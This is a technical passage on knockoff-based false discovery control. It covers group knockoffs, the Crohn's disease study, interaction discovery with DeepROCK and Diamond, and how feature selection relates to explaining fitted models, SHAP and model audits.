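The remaining variation often comes from correlation. Gu and He (2024), in *A Powerful and Precise Feature-level Filter using Group Knockoffs*, explain that correlated features are hard to select because their knockoff copies must closely resemble them and because the learner cannot easily separate a relevant feature from its null neighbours. Scores such as GRIP2's, which averages over many penalties, help with the second problem, but no score can make up for information missing from the data.

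The usual answer is to ask a coarser question. Dai and Barber (2016), in *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression*, divide the features into groups without looking at the outcome and test whether each group $G$ matters:

$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp X_G \mid X_{-G},$$

where $X_{-G}$ stands for all the features outside the group. *Group knockoffs* only need to satisfy the swap condition for whole groups. This gives the copies much more freedom. Two features with a correlation of 0.9 force their individual copies to stay close to them, but if they form a single group with no other features around, a fresh independent draw of the pair is a valid copy.

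The learner then needs one score per group, such as the sum of the SHAP values of its columns, and the filter runs as before with one $W$ per group. *Deep-gKnock* (2019) does this with a neural network. Dai and Barber proved FDR control for linear regression, and the coin-flip argument works the same way for groups when the feature distribution is known. *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* (2020) found that group copies gain more power when the generator makes columns hard to reconstruct from one another.

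When features are selected in groups, the FDR is the expected share of selected *groups* that are null. Selecting a group means that at least one of its features carries information about the outcome that the other groups lack, but it doesn't identify which one. Suppose an analysis selects ten groups of six features, one group is null, and the others contain one relevant feature each. The false discovery proportion is 10% for groups, but it would be 85% if all 60 features were read as discoveries, because 51 of them are null.

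Gu and He measured this trade-off on 1,000 real genetic variants from a study of Alzheimer's disease. They simulated 500 outcomes for 5,000 people, with ten relevant variants each time. The ordinary filter found only about 60% of the relevant variants, even at a target of 20%, but it usually selected one variant per group. The group filter found about 80% of the relevant groups at a target of 10%. The groups it selected averaged more than six variants, and the weakest correlation within a group was typically below 0.2.

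Gu and He's own method tests a hypothesis between the two, that a single feature is independent of the outcome given all the features *outside its group*. Under this definition two duplicate features both count as relevant, whereas the usual definition makes both null. Group copies only allow whole groups to be swapped, so the signs of $W$ within a group are no longer independent, and Gu and He had to modify the filter. In their experiments the method had power comparable to the group filter and identified the relevant variants more precisely.

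### The Crohn's disease analysis

Candès and colleagues faced both problems in their study of Crohn's disease, which covered 1,917 patients and 2,996 healthy people. Group copies existed only for linear regression at the time, so they clustered the 377,749 variants, using a correlation cutoff of 0.5, and tested one representative per cluster. This gave 71,145 clusters, averaging just over five variants each, and no two representatives had a correlation above 0.5.

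Candès and colleagues could have chosen the representatives with a rule that ignores the outcome, such as taking the variant whose rarer form is most common. That version made about 50% more discoveries than the original analysis of the data. To gain more power, they tested each variant's association with the disease in only a random 20% of the people (983) and chose the variant with the smallest p-value in each cluster.

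Reusing these 983 people in the ordinary way would have favoured the originals, as screening on the same outcomes does. If a null cluster had five independent variants and its representative were the one with the strongest chance association, the representative would have a stronger association than a fresh copy in these people's data five times out of six. The filter assumes one time out of two. Correlation within the cluster reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

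Candès and colleagues avoided the bias by making the copies identical to the originals for the 983 people, so that a swap changes nothing in their rows. They drew ordinary copies for the other 3,930.

They scored the columns with a lasso and ran the filter ten times at a target of 10%. Each run selected 18 clusters on average, compared with 9 discoveries in the original analysis. The ten runs selected 38 different clusters in total, but only five of these appeared in every run. The table compares these clusters with the regions found in a later study by Franke and colleagues, which had about ten times as many people. The table counts near misses as matches.

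| Runs that selected the cluster | Clusters | Matched in the larger study |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 or 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 or 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 or 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 11 | 4 |

Of the 18 clusters that the filter selected in at least half of the runs, 13 match the larger study, compared with 7 of the other 20. Selection frequency was therefore informative, although a cluster without a match may still be real. The FDR guarantee covers each of the ten lists separately but not the 38 clusters together. Xie and Lederer's bound on the FDR for a union of ten lists, each at 10%, is 100%.

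Comparing 18 with 9 somewhat overstates the gain, because several selected clusters lie in the same stretch of the genome. Two overlap on chromosome 1, two overlap on chromosome 5, and three on chromosome 16 fall within one region of the larger study. Counting each stretch once lowers the average from 18 to between 15 and 16.

Neighbouring clusters may each contain a relevant variant, or both may reflect a single variant between them that is missing from the data. Candès and colleagues also considered chance and errors in the feature distribution as explanations. They thought such errors unlikely because the estimated correlations between the overlapping representatives closely matched the observed ones.

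Using representatives can also lead to the selection of clusters that contain no relevant variant. If the relevant variant in a cluster is not its representative, a correlated representative from a neighbouring cluster may carry information about that variant that the cluster's own representative lacks. The neighbouring representative is then relevant among the representatives, although its own cluster is null. Candès and colleagues allowed for this in their simulations by placing relevant variants anywhere in the clusters, and the FDR stayed under control.

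Some discoveries are also much less specific than others, because the clusters vary greatly in size. One cluster has a single variant, while another, selected in six runs, has 1,145 variants spread over 7.7 million DNA letters. Selecting the larger cluster is evidence only that something in that stretch matters.

### What to report

Analysts who publish a list of selected features should report the target level $q$ and whether they used the plain or the knockoff+ threshold. They should also report the knockoff generator, the data used to estimate the feature distribution, the learner, and the score. If they tested groups or representatives, they should include the clustering rule and the members of each selected group.

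The report should also give the number of runs, the rule that combined them, and how often each feature was selected, including features that missed the final list. The analyst should fix the number of runs and the rule in advance, since adding runs until the list looks right amounts to choosing a random seed by its result. A frequency of 100% means that the selection did not depend on the draw of the knockoff copies. The frequency is not the probability that the feature is relevant, because a null feature that matches the outcome by chance in one sample can be selected in every run on that sample.

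## Finding interactions between features

A list of selected features does not show how the features combine. Suppose knockoffs select age and blood pressure as relevant to heart disease. The list would be the same whether each adds separately to the risk or high blood pressure matters only in older patients. Forests and neural networks can learn either pattern, which is a major reason people use them.

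Biologists can usually test perhaps 10 gene interactions in the laboratory, not 100 or 1,000, according to Yang Lu, who helped develop both of the main methods below (UW-Madison, *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions*). Since 1,000 genes form 499,500 pairs, biologists need a short list with few false positives.

Two features have a *non-additive interaction* in a function if the function cannot be split into a sum of two parts, one without the first feature and one without the second. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* with $x_1x_2$ and $\log(x_1x_2)$. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the product when $x_2 = 1$ and 3 when $x_2 = 3$, so the two features interact. The logarithm equals $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, so the features do not interact,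 and the same change adds $\log 2$ whatever the value of $x_2$.

Changing the scale of the outcome, for example by taking its logarithm, can remove an interaction between two features, but it does not change which features are null.

### Why the filter does not carry over to pairs

In the augmented data, every pair of features has four versions: the two originals, the first original with the second copy, the first copy with the second original, and the two copies. The ordinary filter needs one $W$ per hypothesis and a swap that reverses the sign of that $W$ without changing any other. But swapping a feature with its copy affects every pair that contains it. With 30 features there are 435 pairs and only 30 swaps, so the signs for null pairs cannot be independent coin flips.

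Pairs of relevant features that do not interact are harder to handle. If age and blood pressure both matter but their effects add up, reporting them as an interaction is a false discovery. But neither feature is null, so swapping either one with its knockoff changes the distribution of the data, and the original pair is not guaranteed to score like the pairs that contain knockoffs. Common interaction scores also tend to be high for two features that matter separately.

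One way around this is to treat each interaction as a feature. *Estimation and false discovery control for the analysis of environmental mixtures* (2021) does this for mixtures of pollutants. Samanta and Antonelli built polynomial columns for each pollutant and product columns for each pair, then removed from the products whatever the two pollutants' own columns could explain. They made knockoff copies of all the columns and fitted a group lasso to the originals and copies together. The group lasso keeps or drops a pair's columns as a block. The $W$ of a pair is the size of its coefficients minus the size of its copy's coefficients. They used the plain knockoff threshold because they found knockoff+ too conservative.

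A product column, added to test for an interaction, is an exact function of its two features. The swap condition requires that replacing the product with its knockoff copy leave the joint distribution with those features unchanged, so the copy must equal the product in every row, which makes its $W$ zero. Any copy that gives the method some power violates this condition, and the usual guarantee no longer applies.

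*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) uses knockoffs to find features whose relationship with the outcome has changed. If a model contains interaction terms, the paper says analysts can either find knockoff copies that are valid for the transformed columns or group the scores by original feature. Grouping keeps the knockoff guarantee, but it selects single features and does not identify which ones interact.

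### DeepROCK's interaction scores

*DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) uses KnockoffGAN to make copies of the features only, and computes the pair scores from a trained neural network. The network begins with DeepPINK's paired-input layer, which combines each feature only with its own copy, followed by an ordinary multilayer perceptron.

They tried two kinds of interaction score. The weight-based score measures how strongly two columns meet in the first hidden layer:

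$$s_{ij} = \sum_u (z_i\, a_{iu})(z_j\, a_{ju})\, v_u.$$

Here $z_i$ is the weight of column $i$ in the paired layer, $a_{iu}$ is the weight from there to hidden unit $u$, and $v_u$ is the product of the later weight matrices, which summarises the unit's influence on the output. If two columns reach a unit with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 and the unit's influence is 2, that unit contributes 0.4. Two columns that share no unit have a score of zero. The derivative-based score uses the second derivative of the network's output with respect to both columns, accumulated over the rows. For an additive function, this derivative is zero.

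Using either score directly failed to control the false discovery rate. Chen and colleagues suspect that two features with strong separate effects get a higher pair score than two random features, even when neither pair interacts. DeepROCK therefore divides by the columns' own importance scores $s_i$ and $s_j$:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{|s_{ij}|}{\sqrt{|s_i\, s_j|}}.$$

A pair with an interaction score of 3 gets an adjusted score of 0.5 if its two features' own scores are 9 and 4, but 3 if both are 1.

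This correction is only partial for the weight-based score. A feature and its copy share all their weights after the paired layer, and the importance of a single column is proportional to $z_i$. After the division, the scores of the four versions of a pair therefore differ only in the factor $\sqrt{|z_i z_j|}$. Suppose two relevant features have paired-layer weights of 0.8 and their copies have 0.2. The original pair scores 16 times as high as the pair of copies before the division and still four times as high afterwards, whether or not the features interact.

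### Counting mixed pairs and copy pairs

DeepROCK estimates false discoveries with a version of mass spectrometry's decoy method designed for pairs of linked peptides. It counts the feature pairs above a cutoff in three groups: pairs of original features, pairs of one original and one knockoff copy, and pairs of knockoff copies.

If neither feature in a pair is relevant, all four versions of the pair (both originals, both copies, and the two mixed pairs of one original and one copy) are equally likely to pass the cutoff. For each copy pair that passes, we can then expect about two mixed pairs and one false original pair. If one feature is relevant and the other is null, the null feature and its copy are equally likely to appear, so we can expect about one false original pair for each mixed pair.

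Suppose 40 original pairs, 10 mixed pairs and 3 copy pairs pass the cutoff. The 3 copy pairs account for 6 of the mixed pairs and 3 false original pairs. The other 4 mixed pairs account for 4 more false original pairs. So an estimated 7 of the 40 original pairs are false, which equals the number of mixed pairs minus the number of copy pairs.

According to *False discovery rate estimation and heterobifunctional cross-linkers*, this subtraction is only approximate for most peptide data, where the two ends of a link are interchangeable, though the error shrinks quickly as the database grows. This error doesn't arise for features because DeepROCK leaves out pairs made of a feature and its own copy. With 30 features, this leaves 435 original, 870 mixed and 435 copy pairs.

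Writing $N_{\text{mixed}}(t)$, $N_{\text{copy}}(t)$ and $N_{\text{all}}(t)$ for the numbers of mixed pairs, copy pairs and all pairs that score at least $t$, the threshold is

$$T = \min\left\{t : \frac{N_{\text{mixed}}(t) - N_{\text{copy}}(t)}{N_{\text{all}}(t)} \le q\right\}.$$

In the example, the ratio is 7/53, or 13%. But the method reports only the 40 original pairs, and 7 false pairs among 40 is 17.5%. Dividing by all 53 pairs therefore understates the error.

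Chen and colleagues do not prove that this rule controls the FDR, and in general it does not. Suppose no feature matters and the copies are exact. Each pair has four versions, since either feature can be the original or its copy. The highest-scoring pair is equally likely to be any of the four, so it is an original pair a quarter of the time. When it is, the ratio at a cutoff equal to its score is 0/1, so DeepROCK selects at least that pair. The FDR is therefore at least 25%, whatever the target. Plain knockoff has the same weakness, which knockoff+ removes by adding 1 to the count of knockoffs.

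The subtraction can also make the estimate negative. *A community audit of error control in crosslinking mass spectrometry* found one program whose output contained far more decoy-only pairs than mixed pairs. Even random data should contain about twice as many mixed pairs as decoy-only pairs, so a shortage of mixed pairs indicates a problem. An analyst can run the same check on feature pairs.

The derivation also covers only false pairs in which at most one feature is relevant. For pairs of relevant features that do not interact, the method relies entirely on the correction to the score.

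### What DeepROCK found

Chen, Noble and Lu simulated outcomes with ten functions that mix single-feature effects and interactions. Each data set had 20,000 rows, half for training and half for testing, and 30 features drawn from a uniform distribution, at most ten of which affected the outcome. One function depends on nine features, which form 36 pairs, but only 11 of those pairs interact. A score that measures only whether each feature matters would therefore select more false pairs than true ones.

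The simulations used ten functions, each repeated 20 times, with a target FDR of 20%. The uncorrected scores found nearly every interaction but exceeded the target. With the correction, the FDR stayed well below 20%. The paired layer gave much higher power than a network without it, and the derivative-based score found more interactions than the weight-based one. But all ten functions contain interactions, so the simulations do not cover purely additive outcomes, where every selected pair would be false.

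The real data came from 7,809 DNA sequences in fruit fly embryos. The outcome was whether a sequence acts as an enhancer, meaning it switches on a gene in a particular pattern. The features recorded how strongly 23 transcription factors (proteins that regulate genes) and 13 chemical modifications of DNA-packaging proteins were present at the sequence. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, DeepROCK reported 17 pairs of transcription factors with the weight-based score and 14 with the derivative-based score. A list of well-established physical interactions included 9 of the 17 pairs and 7 of the 14, and a database of experiments supported another 3 and 4, respectively.

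That leaves 5 of 17 and 3 of 14 pairs without direct support. Some of these may be real interactions, since the list is incomplete. A match is only indirect evidence, because two proteins can physically interact without having a non-additive effect on the outcome.

Chen and colleagues attribute the unsupported pairs to transitive effects, where Snail and Zelda may get a high score if each interacts with Twist. But such a pair can be a false discovery under the definition of a non-additive interaction. For example, the function $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ has no interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$, because no term contains both.

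### Diamond

Diamond, a method by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, has the same aim but works with many learners. According to UW-Madison, the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. The results here are from the preprint.

Where DeepROCK divides by the members' own scores, Diamond uses a regression. It treats the interaction score $e_{ij}$ from any existing method as a sum:

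$$e_{ij} = s_{ij} + g_i(e_i) + g_j(e_j) + b_{ij} + \text{noise}.$$

The numbers $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the importance scores of the two columns alone, and the smooth curves $g_i$ and $g_j$ convert them into an expected contribution to the pair's score. The bias $b_{ij}$ depends on which columns are in the pair and not on the model's predictions. The remainder, $s_{ij}$, is the non-additive interaction.

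The program fits the curves and biases to all pairs at once and treats each pair's residual as its interaction effect. This relies on most pairs having no interaction, so that the fit predicts the score a pair would get from its features' separate effects. For example, if pairs of features with importance scores of 5 and 4 typically score 2, such a pair that scores 2.1 has a residual of 0.1, and one that scores 3.5 has a residual of 1.5.

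The fit also weights each pair based on how likely it is to contain a knockoff copy, as estimated by a logistic regression on the two features' individual scores. This step uses the labels that distinguish original features from copies, which the proof for single features does not allow.

Like DeepROCK, Diamond counts false pairs by subtracting the number of copy pairs from the number of mixed pairs. But it divides by the number of original pairs only, which gives an estimate of 17.5% in the example above. Diamond also does not add 1 to the count.

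Chen and colleagues tested the method with seven learners. Three were neural networks with the paired layer: a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network, and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables. The fourth was a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. For these four, the interaction score was a second derivative averaged over the data. XGBoost and LightGBM were scored with a version of tree SHAP for pairs. The last learner, a factorization machine, fits a coefficient for every pair, and that coefficient was the score.

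On the same ten functions, with the same 20% target, the FDR stayed under control with all seven learners. The perceptron and the transformer had the best power. The convolutional network, which suits images better than tables, had less power. Without the regression step, the FDR exceeded the target.

Three alternatives also failed. Two combined p-values from shuffled data with standard FDR procedures. The third gave each pair the larger of its two features' feature-level FDR estimates, which cannot identify interactions because two relevant features get low estimates whether or not they interact.

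Chen and colleagues also replaced the knockoff copies with independently shuffled columns, and the FDR stayed below the target, with some loss of power. They take this as evidence that Diamond tolerates invalid copies. But the simulated features are independent of one another, so the shuffled columns are essentially valid copies. The test therefore gives no information about correlated features, where shuffled copies are known to fail.

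The paper describes Diamond as guaranteeing FDR control but contains no proof of it. As with DeepROCK, control was only observed in simulations, which used independent features, many rows and a single target level.

On the fruit fly data, three of Diamond's top five pairs were on the list of known interactions when it used the perceptron or either boosting program, four when it used the factorization machine, and all five when it used the transformer. The two methods based on shuffled data had none in their top five. With the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, all but one of the pairs had the same estimated FDR, so the ranking was of little use.

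In a smaller data set, the selected pairs depended on the learner. The data cover 442 diabetes patients and ten measurements, which form 45 pairs, and the outcome is disease progression after a year. With three of six learners, the top pair was body mass index and blood triglycerides, and in the fitted model high triglycerides strengthened the effect of body mass index. The transformer instead picked blood pressure with high-density lipoprotein, and age with sex. Chen and colleagues support the first pair by citing studies that link high body mass index and high triglycerides to diabetes, but two separate effects would explain those findings equally well.

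Papers also differ in what they count as support from the literature. The DeepROCK and Diamond papers both analysed a survey of 14,407 Americans for interactions that affect mortality, and both reported one between blood urea nitrogen and potassium. The DeepROCK paper lists this pair among its examples of literature support, by combining one study on kidney disease with another on potassium. The Diamond paper makes the same argument but lists the pair among those without direct support.

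## Whether the selected features explain the data or the fitted model

The Diamond paper supported its interaction between body mass index and triglycerides with medical studies, which concern patients, and with the behaviour of a model fitted to data from 442 patients. Work on interpretability often conflates these two kinds of evidence. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021), for example, calls variable selection "similar in concept to global interpretability methods", which are used to find the variables behind a model's decisions across a whole data set. The similarity is limited, because a model can depend heavily on a null feature and make no use of a relevant one.

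### What the guarantee covers

Candès and colleagues define a null feature in terms of only the outcome and the features, so which features are null depends on the population and not on the learner the analyst trains. Replacing a forest with a neural network changes the scores and perhaps the selected features, but the set of features to be found stays the same. The guarantee does not depend on the learner's accuracy, so it holds even when the fitted model is too poor to be worth explaining.

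It is also unclear which fitted model the selected features could describe. A knockoff analysis trains its scoring model on $2p$ columns, the $p$ original features and their knockoff copies, while a hospital's risk model is trained only on the originals. In the scoring model, the copies take some of the importance that would otherwise go to the originals, and methods such as DeepPINK add a layer used only to compare each feature with its copy. Nobody would deploy the scoring model, because it needs a knockoff copy of each new patient's measurements, and a fresh random copy could change the patient's predicted risk.

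An analyst can retrain on the selected features alone, as Wang and colleagues did with the intensive care data, so that the new model cannot use any others. The list still does not describe the original model. Retraining can also make a null feature useful. If the filter misses a relevant feature and selects a null feature that correlates with it, the null feature now carries information that no other selected feature supplies, and the new model will rely on it.

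### A null feature that the model uses

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99, like readings of the same quantity from two devices. The outcome is $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$. Once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ gives no further information about $Y$, so $X_2$ is null and selecting it would be a false discovery.

The predictions of the model $f = 0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ differ from the ideal ones by $0.5(X_1 - X_2)$. The variance of $X_1 - X_2$ is $1 + 1 - 2(0.99) = 0.02$, so the mean squared error rises by only $0.25 \times 0.02 = 0.005$. But raising $X_2$ by one unit with $X_1$ fixed raises the output by 0.5, as much as the same change in $X_1$ with $X_2$ fixed.

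Learners can easily end up with a model like this. With noise variance 1 and 200 rows, the half-and-half model fits better than the true one in about 31% of samples. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights common in neural network training, also favours it, because $0.5^2 + 0.5^2$ is half of $1^2$. Even the model $f = X_2$, which uses only the null feature, adds just 0.02 to the error. A perfect knockoff list would contain only $X_1$, which that model doesn't use.

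The same thing can happen with features that have no connection to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues simulated a feature $X_1$ and a nearly exact copy $X_2$, both independent of the outcome, along with three other features. They trained a linear model with pairwise interactions on 7,000 rows, and it explained 99.7% of the variance in new data. The model included the terms $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which nearly cancel on every row of the data but change the prediction if only one of the two features changes.

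An accurate model can do this only within limits. If $X_j$ is null, the best possible prediction uses only the other features, so any response to $X_j$ beyond what they explain is error. For squared error this gives

$$\text{excess error of } f \;\ge\; \mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average variance of the prediction when $X_j$ varies as it naturally does given the other features. For a linear model with weight $b$ on $X_j$, it equals $b^2$ times the part of $X_j$'s variance that the other features don't explain. A model whose error is within 0.005 of the best possible can therefore give a null feature with variance 1 a weight of at most 0.07 if that feature is independent of the others. The limit rises to 0.16 if the feature has a correlation of 0.9 with a single other feature, and to 0.5 if the correlation is 0.99.

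An analyst who knew which features were null could infer a good deal about any accurate model, at least when correlations between features are modest. Knockoffs do not provide this knowledge, because the filter limits false selections, and a feature it leaves out may be relevant but too weak to detect. The analyst also rarely knows how close a model is to the best possible error, which depends on the unknown amount of noise.

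### A relevant feature that the model does not use

Suppose $X_2$ determines the average of the outcome and $X_1$ affects only its spread. $X_1$ is then relevant, and a doctor who wants to know how uncertain a prediction is would need it. But the best model under squared error predicts only the average, so it depends on $X_2$ alone, however much data there is. Ewald and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that a feature can have zero importance in an optimal model without being null.

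Simple models can leave out relevant features. Linear regression can miss a feature that acts through its square, and a lasso drops weak effects. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) prove in *Null importance* that, under two strong conditions, a feature is null exactly when removing it does not reduce accuracy. The class of models must be rich enough to contain the true distribution of the outcome given the features, and the loss must reward getting that whole distribution right. The selected features are therefore likely to differ from those the deployed model uses when an analyst scores features with a flexible forest and then deploys a linear model.

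### Testing the model's output instead

To explain the model rather than the data, one can run the filter on the model's own predictions, $\hat Y = f(X)$, instead of the outcome. A null feature is then one that is independent of the prediction given the other features. Burns, Thomason and Tansey, in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019), explain why this fails for a neural network with dense connections. The network's output is a deterministic function of all the inputs, and changing any one of them changes the output at least slightly, so no feature is null.

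The filter would still return a list, but its guarantee would be trivial, because when there are no null features, every list has a false discovery proportion of zero, including one drawn at random. The length of the list would depend only on power, which the analyst can raise by computing predictions for more rows. With enough rows, the filter could select even an input that changes the output only in the sixth decimal place.

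Raskutti and colleagues prove that when the outcome is an exact function of the features, a feature is null if and only if the function does not depend on it, under two conditions. The function must be smooth enough in that feature, and the feature must still vary over a continuous range once the others are known. Dense networks with continuous inputs usually meet both conditions, but many other models and data sets do not.

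A sparse model, such as a lasso fitted to 1,000 features, may give 960 of them a weight of exactly zero, and all 960 are then null for $\hat Y$. The argument of Burns and colleagues does not apply to such a model, but a test is hardly necessary, because anyone with the weights can see which are zero. Someone who can only query the model can change one input at a time and check whether the output changes.

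A single decision tree of depth three has at most seven splits, so it uses at most seven features and the rest are null. A forest of 500 trees with 100 splits each has 50,000 splits, and with 1,000 candidate features, nearly every one will probably appear somewhere, so the argument is about as strong for large forests as for networks. Trees break the smoothness condition, since their output is constant between splits and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A test of derivatives would therefore find that the forest uses no features. Conditional independence gives the right answer, because a feature is relevant if even one split on it changes some predictions.

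Rounding the output can also create null features. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each 0 or 1, and a classifier predicts "yes" when $5X_1 + 0.1X_2$ exceeds 2.5. The predicted class depends on $X_1$ alone, so $X_2$ is null, although it would be relevant if the model reported the weighted sum.

Features that the other columns determine are a more serious exception, because they are null even when the model relies on them. For instance, if four yes-or-no columns code the season, all four are null for every outcome, including the output of a model with large weights on each. Candès and colleagues give a similar example in which $X_2$ records whether $X_1$ is positive and has a coefficient of 1 in a logistic regression. They accept that $X_2$ is null, since it adds no information about the outcome given $X_1$. But the model's output still changes if someone enters the wrong value of $X_2$.

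The remaining null features are therefore mostly ones already visible in the model or ones that come from redundancy in the data. Burns and colleagues keep the trained model but change the hypothesis, and test whether the model's output is surprising compared with its output for plausible alternative values of a feature.

An analyst could also change the inputs to a learned model by drawing $X_1$ and $X_2$ independently and computing $f$ for each row. Candès and colleagues mention sensitivity analysis of numerical models, such as climate models, as a good setting for knockoffs because the researchers choose the inputs and so know their distribution exactly. With independent inputs, both features would clearly be relevant to $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$, and only $X_2$ would be relevant to $f = X_2$. This makes the null hypothesis a statement about the function. However, most of the rows could never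 occur. Two readings that differ by about 0.14 in the real data would differ by about 1.4, and the model was not trained on such data.

### True to the model or true to the data

Users of SHAP have argued over the same choice. A SHAP score requires the model's expected prediction when only some features are known, and there are two ways to fill in the rest. The *interventional* version draws the unknown features from their usual distribution, ignoring the known ones. The *observational*, or conditional, version draws them from their distribution given the known ones.

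Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version with a small example. Two binary features are always equal, and the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. For a person with both features equal to 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The interventional version assigns all of this to $X_1$, while the observational version assigns 0.25 to each feature, although the model does not use $X_2$. Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs of a program as causes of its output and distinguish them from the real-world properties they record, so the effect of changing an input depends only on the program.

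In contrast, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* objects that the interventional version feeds the model highly unrealistic inputs made by splicing data points together, which would be justified only if the features were independent. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes a similar position to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who were concerned with risk management and warned of implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

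Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each version is right for some purposes. In one experiment, they used a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is nearly guaranteed, because a feature's interventional value in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what setting the feature to the average removes. The experiment therefore illustrates what the interventional version measures more than it tests that version.

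In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by average absolute SHAP value. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, sometimes the wrong one, and observational values spread the credit to the others in the group. Interventional values worked about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features. That approach took seconds, compared with six hours for the observational calculation.

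Knockoffs do not agree with the observational version either, though "true to the data" might seem the natural label for them. The table gives the SHAP values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ for a person whose value is 1 on both, using the earlier example in which the two features have a correlation of 0.99 and the outcome depends on $X_1$ alone.

| Fitted model | Interventional | Observational | Relevant to the outcome |
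|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 and 0 | 0.505 and 0.495 | $X_1$ only |
| $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | $X_1$ only |
| $X_2$ | 0 and 1 | 0.495 and 0.505 | $X_1$ only |

The interventional values change with the model. The observational values hardly change, but they divide the credit almost equally between a relevant feature and a null one. Conditional independence identifies only $X_1$ as relevant in every row. It is the strictest of the three about redundant features. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, where the two features are always equal, it makes both null.

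*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. If two correlated features have equal effects, switching from one version of SHAP to the other does not make their order stable. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) raise a different problem that also affects knockoffs. Observational scores can credit a feature because of *collider bias*, an association that appears only after conditioning on a common effect. They correct for this using knowledge of the causal structure, which made some associations in their data vanish or reverse.

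### When the aim is scientific discovery

A geneticist looking for variants that influence a disease wants to learn about the disease, not the particular network that produced the scores. Many models may predict equally well, and a description of one includes its arbitrary details, such as a weight of 0.5 on a redundant column. The knockoff list suits the geneticist because it describes the data rather than the fitted model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) warns that importance computed from an inaccurate model need not reflect importance in the process that generated the data. Knockoffs are less affected by this problem than other importance scores, because an inaccurate learner mainly reduces their power.

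Researchers commonly treat explanations of a fitted model as findings about the data, and this often leads to errors. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business research papers that explained a model with SHAP or with LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. Of these papers, 42% drew conclusions about the data, such as whether a feature has a positive or negative effect, which of two features is more important, or which features are the most influential. Ragodos and colleagues then simulated data in which the true relationship was linear, and the explanations typically did not match the true effects. SHAP values are particularly unsuited to judging the direction of an effect. A feature with a positive effect gets a negative SHAP value for anyone below the average on that feature, because SHAP measures the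 effect of differing from the average.

Knockoffs support a claim that certain features matter, with a known error rate, but not a claim about direction or which feature matters more. A relevant feature also need not be a cause of the outcome. Suppose a drug has no effect on a disease but raises the result of a blood test, and the disease raises it too. Among all patients, taking the drug is unrelated to having the disease. Among patients with the same high test result, those on the drug are less likely to be ill, since the drug already explains the result. A model that predicts the disease from the test should therefore also use the drug, and the filter is right to select it even though it does not cause the disease.

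### When the aim is auditing a system

A knockoff list can mislead an auditor who needs to know what a particular model does, because it can omit features the model uses and include features it doesn't. Suppose that loan repayment depends only on income, that one group of applicants has lower incomes on average, and that a bank's model penalises both low income and membership of the group. Knockoffs applied to the repayment records would correctly treat group membership as null. An auditor who took the list as a description of the model would then clear it, even though it treats applicants with the same income differently. If membership did predict repayment after accounting for income but the bank had left it out of the model, the list could include membership even though the model never uses it.

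Changing the learner would not help, because the hypothesis is about repayment and the complaint is about the model. Raskutti and colleagues make a similar point about definitions of fairness, which they treat as different ways for a protected attribute to be irrelevant. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute. Equalized odds requires this independence among people with the same true outcome. Individual fairness, in their reading, requires that the function not respond to the attribute for a given person. All three concern the prediction, so an auditor cannot check any of them with a filter applied only to the true outcome.

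Audits also cover inputs outside the usual distribution, such as readings from a broken sensor or an application with one manipulated answer. Valid knockoff copies follow the feature distribution, so they never test the model on such inputs. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, raising $X_2$ by one unit while $X_1$ stays fixed shifts it by seven standard deviations of its distribution given $X_1$. Knockoffs are right to disregard this shift when the question is about the population, but it is what happens when one of the two devices fails.

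An auditor with access to the model can run it on these cases, and interventional scores are a natural summary of the results. People may also find them easier to read. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a variant that treats all the absent features as independent highest for clarity, although it produces even more unrealistic inputs. An auditor without access has fewer options. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from the data and the predictions alone, and acknowledges that they can only be true to the data.

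Interventional scores also have a limitation, since they miss a model's dependence on a feature through other features. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from the age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference of 25,535 Americans. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its observational value was nonzero because it correlates with the inputs. They point out that observational values could therefore reveal a model that still depends on a sensitive attribute through other features after its developers have removed the attribute itself.

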